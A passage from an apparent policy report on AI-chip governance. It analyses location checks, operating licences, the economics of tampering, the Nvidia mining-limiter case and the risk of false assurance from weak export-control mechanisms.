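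Another option is to require several governments to approve each large training run before it starts. Ansari compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. The requirement could prevent a dangerous run from starting but wouldn't stop someone from misusing a model that already exists. Ansari rates the idea as speculative. There is no prototype, and nobody has settled what happens if one government doesn't reply.

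Neither records nor blocks can reliably show that an emergency is under way, since a runaway model may use its chips the same way a popular chatbot does. People have to recognise the danger and decide to act, and the time they take counts towards *R*. Training or running a model on many small clusters makes it harder to halt, because officials have no single site to shut down. Harack and colleagues rate agreements on detecting and responding to computational emergencies as unverifiable today, and only "maybe" verifiable after five years of serious work.

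### Ansari's four scenarios

Ansari sorts mechanisms by who governs whom rather than by goal, using four scenarios: regulation within one country, an agreement between two countries, a multilateral treaty with its own verification body, and voluntary rules adopted by companies. The table lists the mechanisms Ansari considers most suitable for each scenario and groups them by whether they work on the chip and can restrict it.

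| Scenario | Evidence from the chip | Restrictions in the chip | Measures outside the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | TEE attestation | None | Cloud billing data; customer identity checks; workload classifiers; legal licences for large training runs |
| Bilateral agreement | Location verification; remote attestation | Expiring certificates; remote disablement | Export controls; controls on chipmaking equipment |
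| Multilateral treaty | Compute metering; proof of training; FlexHEG claims | Off-switches; approval of training runs by several governments | Physical inspections; controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Industry self-regulation | TEE attestation | None | Cloud billing data; cloud companies' control over access; internal licensing policies |

Restrictions in the chip appear only in the two international scenarios, which fits the authority condition. A domestic regulator has less need for them because it can fine a company or order a cloud provider to suspend the company's account. A government has no such power over a rival state's data centres.

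The scenarios that most need chip mechanisms depend on the ones that will take longest to develop and deploy. Ansari expects the main treaty mechanisms to take six to eight years or more. Governments can require new features most easily while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari estimates that this advantage could erode by about 2032 or, more optimistically, 2036. Work that began in April 2026 would therefore finish in 2032 at the earliest, when the advantage might already be disappearing.

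The mapping also shows that much depends on measures outside the chip. Voluntary schemes rely largely on data and controls that cloud companies already have. Even the multilateral treaty, which uses the most advanced hardware, needs people to inspect buildings.

### Harmful work that looks harmless

Suppose two laboratories each use 1,000 chips for a day to predict how new molecules will affect the human body, one to find medicines and the other to find poisons. They run the same program on similar data, so their usage logs match and a cap restricts them equally. The harm depends on what people do with the result, as with the search for software weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a drone. It would be hard for a chip to detect that it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

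Several partial solutions have been proposed for blocking misuse on the chip. A chip might recognise and refuse certain kinds of dangerous biological data, because that data differs from harmless input. It could also run only approved models with their safeguards switched on, which would make misuse harder but would also block harmless new work until somebody approved it. A trusted outsider could tell the chip who the user was and what the work was for, but that outsider would then have the power to decide who may use the chip.

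The most extreme restriction would be a chip with one model's weights built into the metal, so that it can run no other model. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, considers this theoretically possible but too inflexible for an industry that releases new models so often. It suggests instead making it impossible to run dangerous software undetected. A TEE could help by proving which program ran, but someone would first have to know which programs are dangerous.

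Lowering the size limit doesn't solve the problem either. Ansari cites work showing that models far below today's thresholds can pose significant safety risks. A limit low enough to block those models would also disrupt much ordinary academic and business computing.

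## Who gains from tampering with each kind of mechanism

Each of these uses depends on the mechanism still working after years in the owner's building, and the owner's reason to tamper depends on the kind of mechanism. Removing a block restores the use of the chip, while falsifying a record doesn't make the chip any more useful and benefits the owner only if the truth would have led to a penalty.

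### A simple model

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study, treats anyone who wants a dangerous AI capability as weighing its value against the cost of acquiring it. An owner deciding whether to tamper can make the same comparison for each chip. Removing a block pays when

*V* > *c* + *F* / *N* + *E*,

where *V* is the value of the restored use, *c* is the cost of applying the method to one chip, *F* is the one-off cost of finding the method, and *N* is the number of chips that share that one-off cost. *E* is the expected penalty for tampering, meaning the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. Falsifying a record pays when

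*D* > *c* + *F* / *N* + *E*,

where *D* is the fall in the expected penalty for whatever the true record would have revealed.

Burga's proposal for rebuilding.tech values 1,700 H100-equivalents at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. The other values here are illustrative. Suppose a tampering method costs $5 million to find and $2,000 per chip to apply, with a 4% chance of a $25,000 penalty per chip, so *E* is $1,000.

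A smuggler has diverted some chips, and the issuer has stopped renewing their licences. Unlocking a chip raises its value to the smuggler from nothing to $25,000. Doing so has a one-off cost of $5 million, plus $3,000 per chip. With 100 chips, the total cost is $53,000 per chip, more than twice what the smuggler would gain from unlocking it. With 10,000 chips, the total falls to $3,500 per chip, so the smuggler makes $21,500 on each, or $215 million altogether.

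Suppose a company in Malaysia has secretly sold its chips to a buyer in China and faces a penalty of $20,000 per chip if the US government finds out. True location records would raise the chance of a penalty from 10% to 60%. False records would bring it back to 10%, saving the company an expected $10,000 per chip. At the same costs as before, the company would lose money by falsifying the records of 100 chips but gain $6,500 per chip by falsifying those of 10,000.

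| Owner and aim | Gain per chip | Net result per chip, 100 chips | Net result per chip, 10,000 chips | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler removes a block | $25,000 | −$28,000 | +$21,500 | 228 |
| Company that penalties can reach falsifies a record | $10,000 | −$43,000 | +$6,500 | 715 |
| Smuggler that penalties can't reach falsifies a record | $0 | −$52,000 | −$2,500 | Never |
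| Honest owner falsifies a record | $0 | −$53,000 | −$3,500 | Never |
| Honest owner removes a block to avoid outages | $200 | −$52,800 | −$3,300 | Never |

With these values, a firm limited to 200 chips a year, as Burga proposes for chips without security features, couldn't recover the cost of finding a way to unlock them. But smugglers can pool their chips, and Burga notes that they can set up a shell company online within days for as little as a few thousand dollars.

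The purchase price is only a rough guide to *V*. If a buyer could get an unrestricted chip on the black market for $35,000, it wouldn't pay $25,000 for a blocked one and then spend more than $10,000 unlocking it. Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has called for research on these mechanisms, argues that they only need to make tampering less attractive than the alternatives, rather than impossible.

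A buyer with no alternative might pay far more than a chip's purchase price to unlock it. The main adversary that Petrie considers for the embedded off-switch is a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion. If the project spent $250 million on 10,000 chips, it would have $750 million left to unlock them, before paying for buildings and power. That is $75,000 per chip, or three times the purchase price.

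### Honest owners and owners that penalties can't reach

An honest owner has nothing to hide, so falsifying a record would cost it money for no return. It may still want to remove a restriction, because the restriction could stop its chips by mistake. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip lasts about three years. Spread over that time, a chip's $25,000 price comes to about $23 a day. If failures at the licence issuer stopped the chip for three days a year, the owner would lose about $200 over the chip's life.

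That isn't enough to justify spending $3,500. Some owners could lose much more, for example if a few idle chips halted a large training run. Many honest owners would also have a reason to remove the block if someone published a way to do it for $50 per chip and governments rarely punished owners who used it. A smuggler could then buy unlocked chips from them.

Some protections against tampering give honest owners more to worry about. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms would be a problem in a cluster of thousands of chips. Suppose each chip destroys itself when it detects tampering and has a 0.1% chance per year of doing so by mistake. An owner of 10,000 chips would lose ten a year, worth $250,000.

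A smuggler that penalties can't reach also gains nothing by falsifying a record, because a true one can't hurt it. If it bought 1,700 chips through a shell company that cost $5,000 to set up, abandoning the company would cost it about $3 per chip. It wouldn't spend $2,000 per chip on false location records to avoid that. Records that do so little to hurt smugglers attract little tampering, so a regulator shouldn't take the absence of tampering as a sign that the records deter smuggling. They can still show which buyers lost their chips and which routes to watch.

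Heavier penalties make true records a stronger deterrent but also make false ones more valuable. If the penalty for the Malaysian company's sale doubled to $40,000 per chip, *D* would double to $20,000. Falsifying the records would then be profitable for sales of at least 295 chips, instead of at least 715. The regulator could offset this by also increasing the penalty for tampering.

### Going silent

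Withholding a record is much easier than falsifying it, since an owner can disconnect the chip. Burga thinks taking chips offline is comparatively easy, but faking their locations on a large scale would be very difficult. Doing so might be feasible only for openly hostile groups with a state's backing and physical access to the chips.

Whether silence pays depends on how the regulator responds. Suppose the Malaysian company disconnects its 10,000 chips at almost no cost.

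- If the regulator ignores silence, the chance of a penalty stays at 10%, and the company gains $10,000 per chip. That is more than the $6,500 it would gain by falsifying the records.
- If the regulator investigates half of the silent chips, the chance rises to 35%, and the company gains $5,000.
- If the regulator treats every silent chip as having failed its check, the chance is 60%, and the company gains nothing.

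A regulator that does nothing when a chip fails to reply gets little benefit from a well-protected key, because the chip's owner has no reason to forge a reply if sending none works just as well.

Silence can be a useful signal because honest owners have little reason to withhold replies. Suppose every diverted chip goes silent, and faults silence 1% of the other chips in a given month. A diverted chip is then 100 times as likely to be silent as one that wasn't diverted, although in a large population most silent chips could still belong to honest owners. Burga points out that a chip's silence removes the evidence that it wasn't smuggled, without proving that it was. BIS could focus on silent chips and spend less time on the ones that keep replying.

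The terms of sale could make it a violation for chips to stop reporting. Longview Philanthropy suggests rules against taking chips offline or transporting them, backed by inspections and tamper-proof cameras. A regulator could then penalise the owner when chips stop reporting without explanation, without proving where they went. This would work on a company with a business to protect, but not on an abandoned shell company.

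Silence doesn't defeat an operating licence, because a disconnected chip stops when its allowance runs out.

### Three tiers of adversary

Ansari argues that "tamper-proof" is not a yes-or-no property and sorts adversaries into three tiers by their resources.

Tier 1 consists of commercial companies trying to avoid licence costs or reporting rules. They mostly look for weaknesses in software. In principle, chip makers can stop them by properly applying existing techniques such as secure boot.

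Tier 2 consists of well-resourced groups other than states, operating where the law is lax. They can physically attack some chips with equipment that anyone can buy, but not on an industrial scale. Ansari doubts that Petrie's allowance of 40,000 transistors per security block leaves enough room for protection against these attackers. The experience of companies that make smartcards and payment terminals suggests that such protection takes extra space, power and design work. The extra space seems manageable, since 10,000 blocks three times as large as Petrie allows would take up only 1.5% of an H100. The added power and design work are harder to estimate.

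Tier 3 consists of states with specialised semiconductor laboratories. Ansari doesn't expect hardware to keep them out of every chip. Under the proposed standard, tampering should cost tiers 1 and 2 more than complying would, and tampering by tier 3 should leave evidence that others can find later.

An adversary's resources largely determine which methods it can use, but they don't show how much it fears getting caught. CNAS uses a scale based on that fear. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. Covert adversaries will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden, and open adversaries don't care whether they are discovered. A state that has secretly broken a treaty is covert while it wants the other members to keep complying. If it leaves the treaty, it may immediately become open, and *E* may fall to almost nothing even though the state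 has the same laboratories as before.

Longview Philanthropy calls covert adversaries the "sweet spot" for hardware mechanisms. It believes that regulators can check ordinary companies without such mechanisms, and that nobody is likely to stop an open adversary from tampering successfully. If that is right, it is a bigger problem for blocks than for records. A block is most valuable when the law can't reach a chip's owner, but those owners have the least to fear from being caught. Penalties do almost nothing to deter them, so the block has to rely on how hard it is to find and apply a method of tampering.

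### Tamper-evident and tamper-resistant chips

O'Gara and colleagues call a design tamper-resistant if it raises the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some attackers but not all, and tamper-evident if it lets an inspector notice tampering quickly and cheaply but doesn't prevent it. Tamper resistance raises *F* and *c*, and tamper evidence raises *E*.

In guidance quoted in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, recommends techniques that make modification "more difficult, time-consuming, and expensive for adversaries". NIST adds that customised components can make substitutions easier to detect.

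Suppose the owner of a data centre with 10,000 chips alters the meters on 1,000 of them to hide prohibited work. This saves $10,000 per altered chip in expected penalties. At the earlier costs, with *F* now shared among 1,000 chips, tampering costs $8,000 per altered chip, so it is profitable.

Now suppose the chips are tamper-evident and inspectors examine 30 at random, which gives them a 96% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the penalty for discovery is $20,000 per altered chip, *E* rises from $1,000 to $19,200. Tampering then costs $26,200 per altered chip, far more than the owner saves.

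The inspectors needed access to the building and a penalty that the owner cared about, but they didn't need a chip that was hard to alter. CNAS therefore considers tamper-evident chips a promising next step where occasional inspections are possible, with stronger protection in later generations so that fewer visits are needed.

Tamper evidence adds almost nothing to a mechanism that blocks the use of smuggled chips. Inspectors would have to get into the secret data centre to see the damage, and by then they would already have found the chips. Such a mechanism therefore needs tamper resistance, while a record kept in an inspected building can rely largely on tamper evidence.

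If a chip destroys itself when someone opens it, no inspector is needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this design as "tamper-evident chips with enforcement built in" and estimates that it would take one to five years to develop. The design makes failed tampering attempts expensive. If one attempt in five destroyed a $25,000 chip, the average cost of an attempt would rise by $5,000. The survey calls such chips tamper-proof, but O'Gara and colleagues reserve that word for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat.

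The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* sets a standard close to that stricter meaning. Ansari's standard for states, modelled on the IAEA's inspections, is much easier to meet, but it suits only violations slow enough for inspectors to catch in time.

### One chip at a time, or all of them at once

A high cost per chip deters large-scale tampering better than a high one-off cost, because an owner can spread a one-off cost over many chips. In the smuggler's case, *V* minus *E* is $24,000, so if unlocking each chip costs more than that, it is unprofitable however many chips the smuggler has, even if finding the method cost nothing.

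By contrast, a method that cost $100 million to find and $10 per chip to apply would pay for itself at about 4,200 chips. With a million chips, the total cost would be $1,110 per chip, including the expected penalty. The person who found the method could also sell it to other owners.

Governments can therefore tolerate some successful tampering. A laboratory that spends months unlocking five chips still has only five chips, far too few to train a frontier model. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. An attacker who defeated the security blocks in one chip would have to repeat the work on the next. Burga's draft export rule gives a similar example of what should count as costly to circumvent, in which removing the security features takes significant time or money "proportional to the number of items".

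Ansari thinks that attacking thousands of chips individually is economically implausible even for a state. The greater danger is a hidden change during design, manufacture or packaging, which would affect a whole production run. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* likewise warns that a backdoor installed during manufacture can bypass every other security mechanism, and asks chip makers to use anti-tamper measures from the design stage onwards.

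An accidental design flaw can do similar damage. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms, especially complex ones, will probably have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. They calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Mechanisms that produce records can have such flaws too, but an owner has no reason to exploit them unless it wants to falsify the records.

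O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying important parts of the chip so that breaking one design exposes only a fraction of all chips. A smuggler with 400 chips of one design might unlock them for $15,500 each and make a profit. If the chips were split among four designs, each needing its own $5 million unlocking method, the cost would rise to $53,000 each, too much to be profitable. A smuggler with 10,000 chips would still profit, because the three extra methods would add only $1,500 per chip.

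Replacing chips regularly also helps. If a new generation arrives every two years with the known flaws fixed, attackers have to start again. If a block holds for the first two years of a chip's three-year useful life, a smuggler gets at most one year of use from the chip, although that year may still make unlocking it worthwhile.

The protection weakens over time because the equipment for examining and altering chips keeps getting cheaper. Sytsma finds that raising the cost of acquiring a capability mainly affects actors for whom it was barely worthwhile, and delays acquisition for a limited time. Adding $5,000 per chip to the cost of tampering would stop an owner who expected to gain $3,000 from it, but not one who expected to gain $21,500.

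### Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter

Nvidia's mining limiter is an example of a block that many owners wanted to remove. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for video games. Nvidia announced that software on its new RTX 3060 card would detect signs of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half, to leave more cards for gamers (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). It launched a separate product for miners at the same time.

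The card went on sale on 25 February 2021. Within weeks, Nvidia itself released a developer version of its software that removed the mining limit in some configurations. The company had described a "secure handshake" between the software, the chip and the card's firmware, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*. Nvidia withdrew the release, but copies were already circulating, so miners had a way around the limit without having to find one themselves.

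A later release restored the limit, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported. In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made versions of three faster cards. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, their firmware required a minimum software version, so the leaked release did not work on them.

The revised limiter was fully effective for about three months. In August 2021 the mining-software company NiceHash found a way to recover 70% of full speed, and in May 2022 it announced that it could restore full speed on nearly every limited card (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*, 2022). Two newer cards had an updated limiter, but TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported less than two weeks later that NiceHash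 had largely defeated it too.

Journalists confirmed the full unlock. In the test described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, one card's mining speed rose from 77 million to about 109 million calculations per second. The card could then earn around $3.50 a day, so if earnings were proportional to speed, the unlock was worth about $1 a day. That was too little to justify one miner developing a method. But if 100,000 cards had each gained $1 a day, they would have covered a $5 million development cost in 50 days. Each miner only had to install software. Demand was strong enough that someone circulated a fake unlocking tool containing malware.

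The limiter lost its purpose on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using graphics cards for mining. About a month later, Nvidia released software without the limiter, which PC Gamer tested and confirmed in *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022). TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports that the release notes didn't mention the change.

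In Ansari's terms, this was a tier 1 attack, in which a software company found one method and spread the cost over many cards. The full unlock came a little over 14 months after the first sale. Even owners who weren't smugglers had a reason to want it, because they had paid for the hardware and could earn more by using all of it.

An operating licence on an AI chip would have some advantages over the limiter. It wouldn't need to detect a particular kind of work. The limiter did, so miners could adjust their software to avoid detection or mine a second currency with the spare capacity. A data-centre company caught removing a licence check could also lose its supply of new chips, a much larger threat than any a home miner faced. But the reward for tampering would be larger too. A miner gained about a dollar a day per card from the full unlock, while a smuggler who unlocked a $25,000 chip with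 a three-year life would gain about $23 a day.

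## False assurance from records and from blocks

Nvidia could find out that miners had defeated its limiter because NiceHash announced it. A smuggler who unlocked 10,000 AI chips would keep quiet, and the licence issuer might still believe the chips were useless. The issuer would then have false assurance, meaning more confidence in compliance than the mechanism's reliability justifies. Records can also create false assurance, but a bad record misleads people in a different way from a defeated block.

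### Forged, incomplete, outdated and unread records

A good forgery passes the same checks as a genuine record. In 2025, researchers showed that attackers could forge attestations from current commercial hardware. Location checks have a similar weakness. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could extract the key it uses to reply. They propose recognising each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and their proof of concept re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. A verifier would also need to know how hard it is to imitate a fingerprint.

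An incomplete record can mislead even if every entry is true. The usual problem is coverage, the share of the relevant chips and activity that a mechanism monitors. Suppose a location check catches 90% of diversion among the chips it covers, but it covers only 60% of chips. If smugglers divert covered and uncovered chips at the same rate, the check catches 54% of all diversion. Smugglers who know which chips it covers will choose the others, and the figure could fall close to zero.

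Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has a large gap of this kind. Even if each of the roughly 100,000 GPUs it covers were equivalent to three H100s, they would make up only 2% of the world stock that Epoch AI counted in January 2026. The new requirement for neoclouds outside the United States should raise the share. But Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't said when they must comply, which chip generations it will include, or what happens to companies that refuse.

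Some chips are likely to stay outside any system of records. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that smuggled chips may have no formal paperwork and that states may refuse to let anyone track chips in sensitive military data centres. Chips in a shipping crate can't respond to a location check because they have no power.

Records can also cover the right chips but lack the relevant information. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates verifying where a chip is, who has access to it, and what they use it for, and a location record shows only where the chip is.

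Records also go out of date. If a location check happens on the first of each month, an owner can ship the chip abroad on the second and keep a clean record for almost a month. A usage meter has less of this problem because its count accumulates, so each reading covers all the chip's use since the last one.

Predictable checks are easier to cheat. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic" on-site audits as one acceptable mechanism. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise owners can move the evidence before auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal background and says the post isn't deeply researched, but the replica-server case supports the objection, since the conspirators allegedly prepared their fake servers just before an inspection.

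Even an accurate and up-to-date record is useless if nobody acts on it. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company facing questions about chip diversion to China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it with chips.

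Government agencies may also lack the staff to follow up. Burga's proposal for rebuilding.tech describes BIS as chronically underfunded and understaffed. A Bloomberg article listed in CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) examined how staff shortages at BIS could slow American chip exports. An agency that has too few people to process licences may also struggle to read thousands of location alerts.

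### Why a defeated block is hard to notice

When a chip stops sending records, the verifier can at least see that they are missing. A block can fail without any visible change.

Suppose a licence issuer has refused to renew licences for 5,000 diverted chips. If the block works, the chips stop running and the issuer receives nothing from them. The issuer also receives nothing if the smuggler has unlocked 2,000 of them, because an unlocked chip doesn't need a licence. The issuer couldn't tell these cases apart from the lack of requests, and might report to its government that all 5,000 chips were out of use.

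An owner who still has valid licences can hide unlocked chips by continuing to renew those licences. The issuer would then underestimate how much computing the owner is doing. For example, it might have licensed 10²⁴ operations while the unlocked chips performed 10²⁵. A fixed cap provides even less evidence that a chip has been unlocked, since a capped chip doesn't need to contact anyone.

This also weakens the argument that operating licences can reassure governments about chips that a rival says it has lost, because unlicensed chips will stop only if their licence checks still work. A state that had secretly kept the chips could remove the checks in its own laboratories, and inspectors would not know where to look.

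Detecting a defeated block requires separate evidence about the chip. The chip could sign a regular report that its licence check is still in place, but one flaw in the firmware might let an attacker both disable the check and falsify the report. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of defeating the block and a 5% chance of falsifying the report. If the two are independent, the chance of doing both is 0.25%. If the same flaw allows both, the chance is 5%, and the report adds no protection. An electricity meter or a visit by an inspector is more independent because neither relies on the chip's firmware.

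The Chip Security Act is more likely to create false assurance through records than through blocks. Under the text quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill cannot be read to require kill switches or geofencing (restricting chips by location).

### How much a clean record should reassure

A clean record should lower suspicion more when the mechanism catches a larger share of violations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chip owners are breaking the rules, and the mechanism wrongly flags 1% of the honest owners.

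| | Mechanism catches 90% of violations | Mechanism catches 30% of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violators flagged | 90 | 30 |
| Violators with clean records | 10 | 70 |
| Honest owners flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Honest owners with clean records | 891 | 891 |
| Chance that an owner with a clean record is a violator | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| Chance that a flagged owner is a violator | 91% | 77% |

Before the check, each owner had a 10% chance of being a violator. A clean record from the better mechanism reduces this to 10 out of 901, or 1.1%. With the weaker mechanism it is still 70 out of 961, or 7.3%. In general, if *p* is the share of violators, *s* the share of violations caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an owner with a clean record is a violator is

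*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose there are 100 violators. A regulator that believes its mechanism catches 90% of them when it catches 30% will think that ten have clean records, when 70 do. The mistake would be hard to notice from the alarms, since 77% of them are still correct. The regulator would also see 39 alarms instead of 99, and might take the lower number as a sign that owners were complying.

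The 10% starting figure is probably too high for the world as a whole. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling into China equals about 3.3% of the AI computing capacity sold worldwide by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.5% to 8%. If 3.3% of owners were violators, an owner with a clean record would have a 0.3% chance of being a violator under the better mechanism and a 2.4% chance under the weaker one. The share of violators could be much higher among buyers on known smuggling routes.

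A year of clean monthly records is much stronger evidence than a single clean record only if each check gives a new chance of catching the violation. With 12 monthly checks, each with an independent 30% chance of catching a violator, only 1.4% of violators would pass all 12, and the chance that an owner with a full year of clean records was a violator would fall to 0.2%.

But the mechanism might catch 30% of violations because the other 70% of violators have copied their chips' keys and would pass every check. After a year, 70 violators and about 798 honest owners would still have clean records, so an owner with a clean record would have an 8% chance of being a violator. That is slightly higher than the 7.3% after a single check because random false alarms would have removed more honest owners.

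The regulator therefore needs to test how many violations its mechanism misses, for example by inspecting a random sample of owners with clean records. If 1.1% of those owners are violators, 100 inspections should find about one. If 7.3% are, the same inspections should find about seven, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 2,000. If inspectors visited only silent chips, in line with Burga's suggestion for saving effort, a successful forger would escape inspection and BIS might never discover how often its checks failed.

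### When most silent chips are innocent

A regulator can also be too suspicious of silent chips. Suppose it monitors 100,000 chips, of which smugglers have diverted 500, and all 500 have gone silent. Another 2% of the remaining 99,500, or 1,990 chips, are silent for innocent reasons, such as repairs or network faults. Only 500 of the 2,490 silent chips, about one in five, have been diverted.

These leads are still useful. An inspector choosing chips at random would need 200 attempts on average to find a diverted one, compared with five among the silent chips. But a regulator that fined every owner of a silent chip would be wrong four times out of five. If the chips shut down whenever they missed a check, 1,990 chips that had not been diverted would stop working along with the diverted ones.

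Waiting for a second month of silence would remove many of the false leads. If innocent faults were independent from month to month, only about 40 chips that had not been smuggled would be silent both times, and 93% of the remaining leads would be real. But waiting would give smugglers another month, and some innocent faults last longer than a month, so a data centre with a poor connection could stay on the list indefinitely.

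The locations of the silent chips can help too. Suppose the chips are spread evenly over 100 data centres. If all 500 diverted chips came from one data centre, about 510 of its chips would be silent, compared with about 20 at each of the others, so an inspector would know to go there first. Smugglers could hide better by taking five chips from every data centre, but they would need accomplices in all 100.

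The share of leads that are real also depends on how common diversion is. If smugglers had taken 3.3% of the chips, close to the share from Epoch AI's median estimate, the silent chips would include 3,300 that had been diverted and 1,934 that had not. Almost two-thirds of the leads would then be real.

### What CSET expects from location checks

In its September 2026 report on tracking chips, CSET recommends using location checks as a source of leads. It expects the checks to help enforcement by flagging chips for investigators and making smuggling more expensive, but argues that they have serious shortcomings, which limit their net value and have received too little attention.

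The report judges each way of locating chips by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. A method that fails either of the last two criteria can give false assurance, because owners can cheat an insecure method, and results go out of date if nobody can repeat the check.

CSET compared five kinds of method: in-person inspection, video inspection, inspection by mail, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, estimates based on a chip's network connections, and timed replies. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only in-person inspections and timed replies currently meet all four criteria. The others aren't secure enough, and some are also weak on accuracy or verifiability.

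As the replica-server case suggests, in-person inspections can still fail if the inspector checks labels instead of asking each chip for a signed reply.

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how much physical inspections and timed checks would cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks did. CSET also expects timed checks to scale better, because servers can contact many chips without anyone travelling to see them.

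CSET calls the cost of a timed system "feasible but non-trivial", which is more cautious than IAPS's 2024 estimate of under $1 million. Investigating the leads would take additional staff time.

CSET recommends combining on-site checks with location software, and Nvidia plans to do so under its new policy for overseas customers, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

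According to Voltgrid News, CSET says timed checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which isn't enough to tell nearby data centres apart. If an approved company sold its chips to a banned one across town, the location record might not change.

A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way from the designer to the final user. If each were responsible only for its own stage, a chip could disappear between two sets of records. CSET would therefore make one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is somewhere else, however many times it is sold. That organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

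At first, regulators would let each company choose how to verify locations. After a testing period, BIS could require the methods that worked best or continue to let companies choose. This way, BIS could find weaknesses before everyone depended on one system. During testing, a company might choose a weak method because it is cheap, so Feldgoise says BIS should initially accept any method that meets all four criteria.

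Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling that the checks would deter "unknowable". A fall in alerts could mean smugglers had given up or had learned to avoid the checks. AI Frontiers argues that even an insecure system would be useful as an early signal for investigators. That is reasonable as long as officials don't treat the absence of a signal as proof that nothing is wrong.

### When other controls depend on the mechanism

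A weak mechanism does the most harm when officials relax another control because of it. Suppose 100 firms in Malaysia each buy as many chips as the rules allow, and ten of them divert everything they buy. If the limit is 200 chips a year and there are no location checks, those ten firms divert 2,000 chips a year.

Now suppose officials introduce a location check that they believe catches 90% of diverted chips, and raise the limit to 1,700 chips per firm. The 90 honest firms can buy 153,000 chips instead of 18,000. The ten smuggling firms can divert 17,000, but officials expect the check to miss only 1,700, fewer than smugglers diverted under the old limit. If the check actually catches only 30%, it will miss 11,900, about six times as many as smugglers diverted under the old limit.

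Even if a check caught 90% of the chips, the 15,300 it flagged would already be in China and would still work unless they also had a block. Officials might stop the firms from buying more the following year, but that wouldn't bring those chips back. Comparing only the undetected chips leaves out the flagged ones, which makes the higher limit look much safer than it is.

According to rebuilding.tech, BIS has already made authorisation to receive chips under its National Validated End User programme depend on the applicant's ability to verify that the chips hadn't left their intended country. The rule mentioned timed replies as a possible method.

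To address the risk of relying on a weak mechanism, Burga proposes tightening the rules only for chips without the security features. Certified chips would keep the yearly limit of 1,700 that applied to all chips at the time, while the limit for ordinary chips would drop to 200. If the certified features proved easy to defeat, firms could buy 1,700 chips a year with no effective protection, as they already could.

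In the example, the ten dishonest firms would divert 17,000 chips both under the existing rule and under Burga's proposal with worthless features. If chip makers didn't seek certification, the firms would be limited to 2,000. The proposal therefore does no worse than the rule it would replace.

It could still do worse than another reform. If the features failed, keeping the limit at 1,700 for certified chips would allow 15,000 more diverted chips than if BIS had lowered it to 200 for everyone. The comparison also depends on the rule in force. The November 2026 rule has since tightened controls on Malaysia, so a new exemption for certified chips would now loosen them, and the United States could end up worse off than before if the features failed.

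Burga's safeguards would require exporters to report evidence of successful tampering immediately and would let BIS revoke a chip model's certification. Revocation would stop further sales under the higher limit, but it couldn't recover chips already shipped. Burga also rejects using the features to justify exports to China or Russia, because motivated states might defeat the features.

Burga cites as a precedent a 2016 BIS rule that exempts sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypt it to a high standard. Large cloud companies adopted the standard and now advertise that they meet it. This is only weak evidence that the same approach would work for chips, because a company holding data usually wants the encryption to work, while a smuggler holding a chip wants its security features to fail.

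### The cost of too little trust

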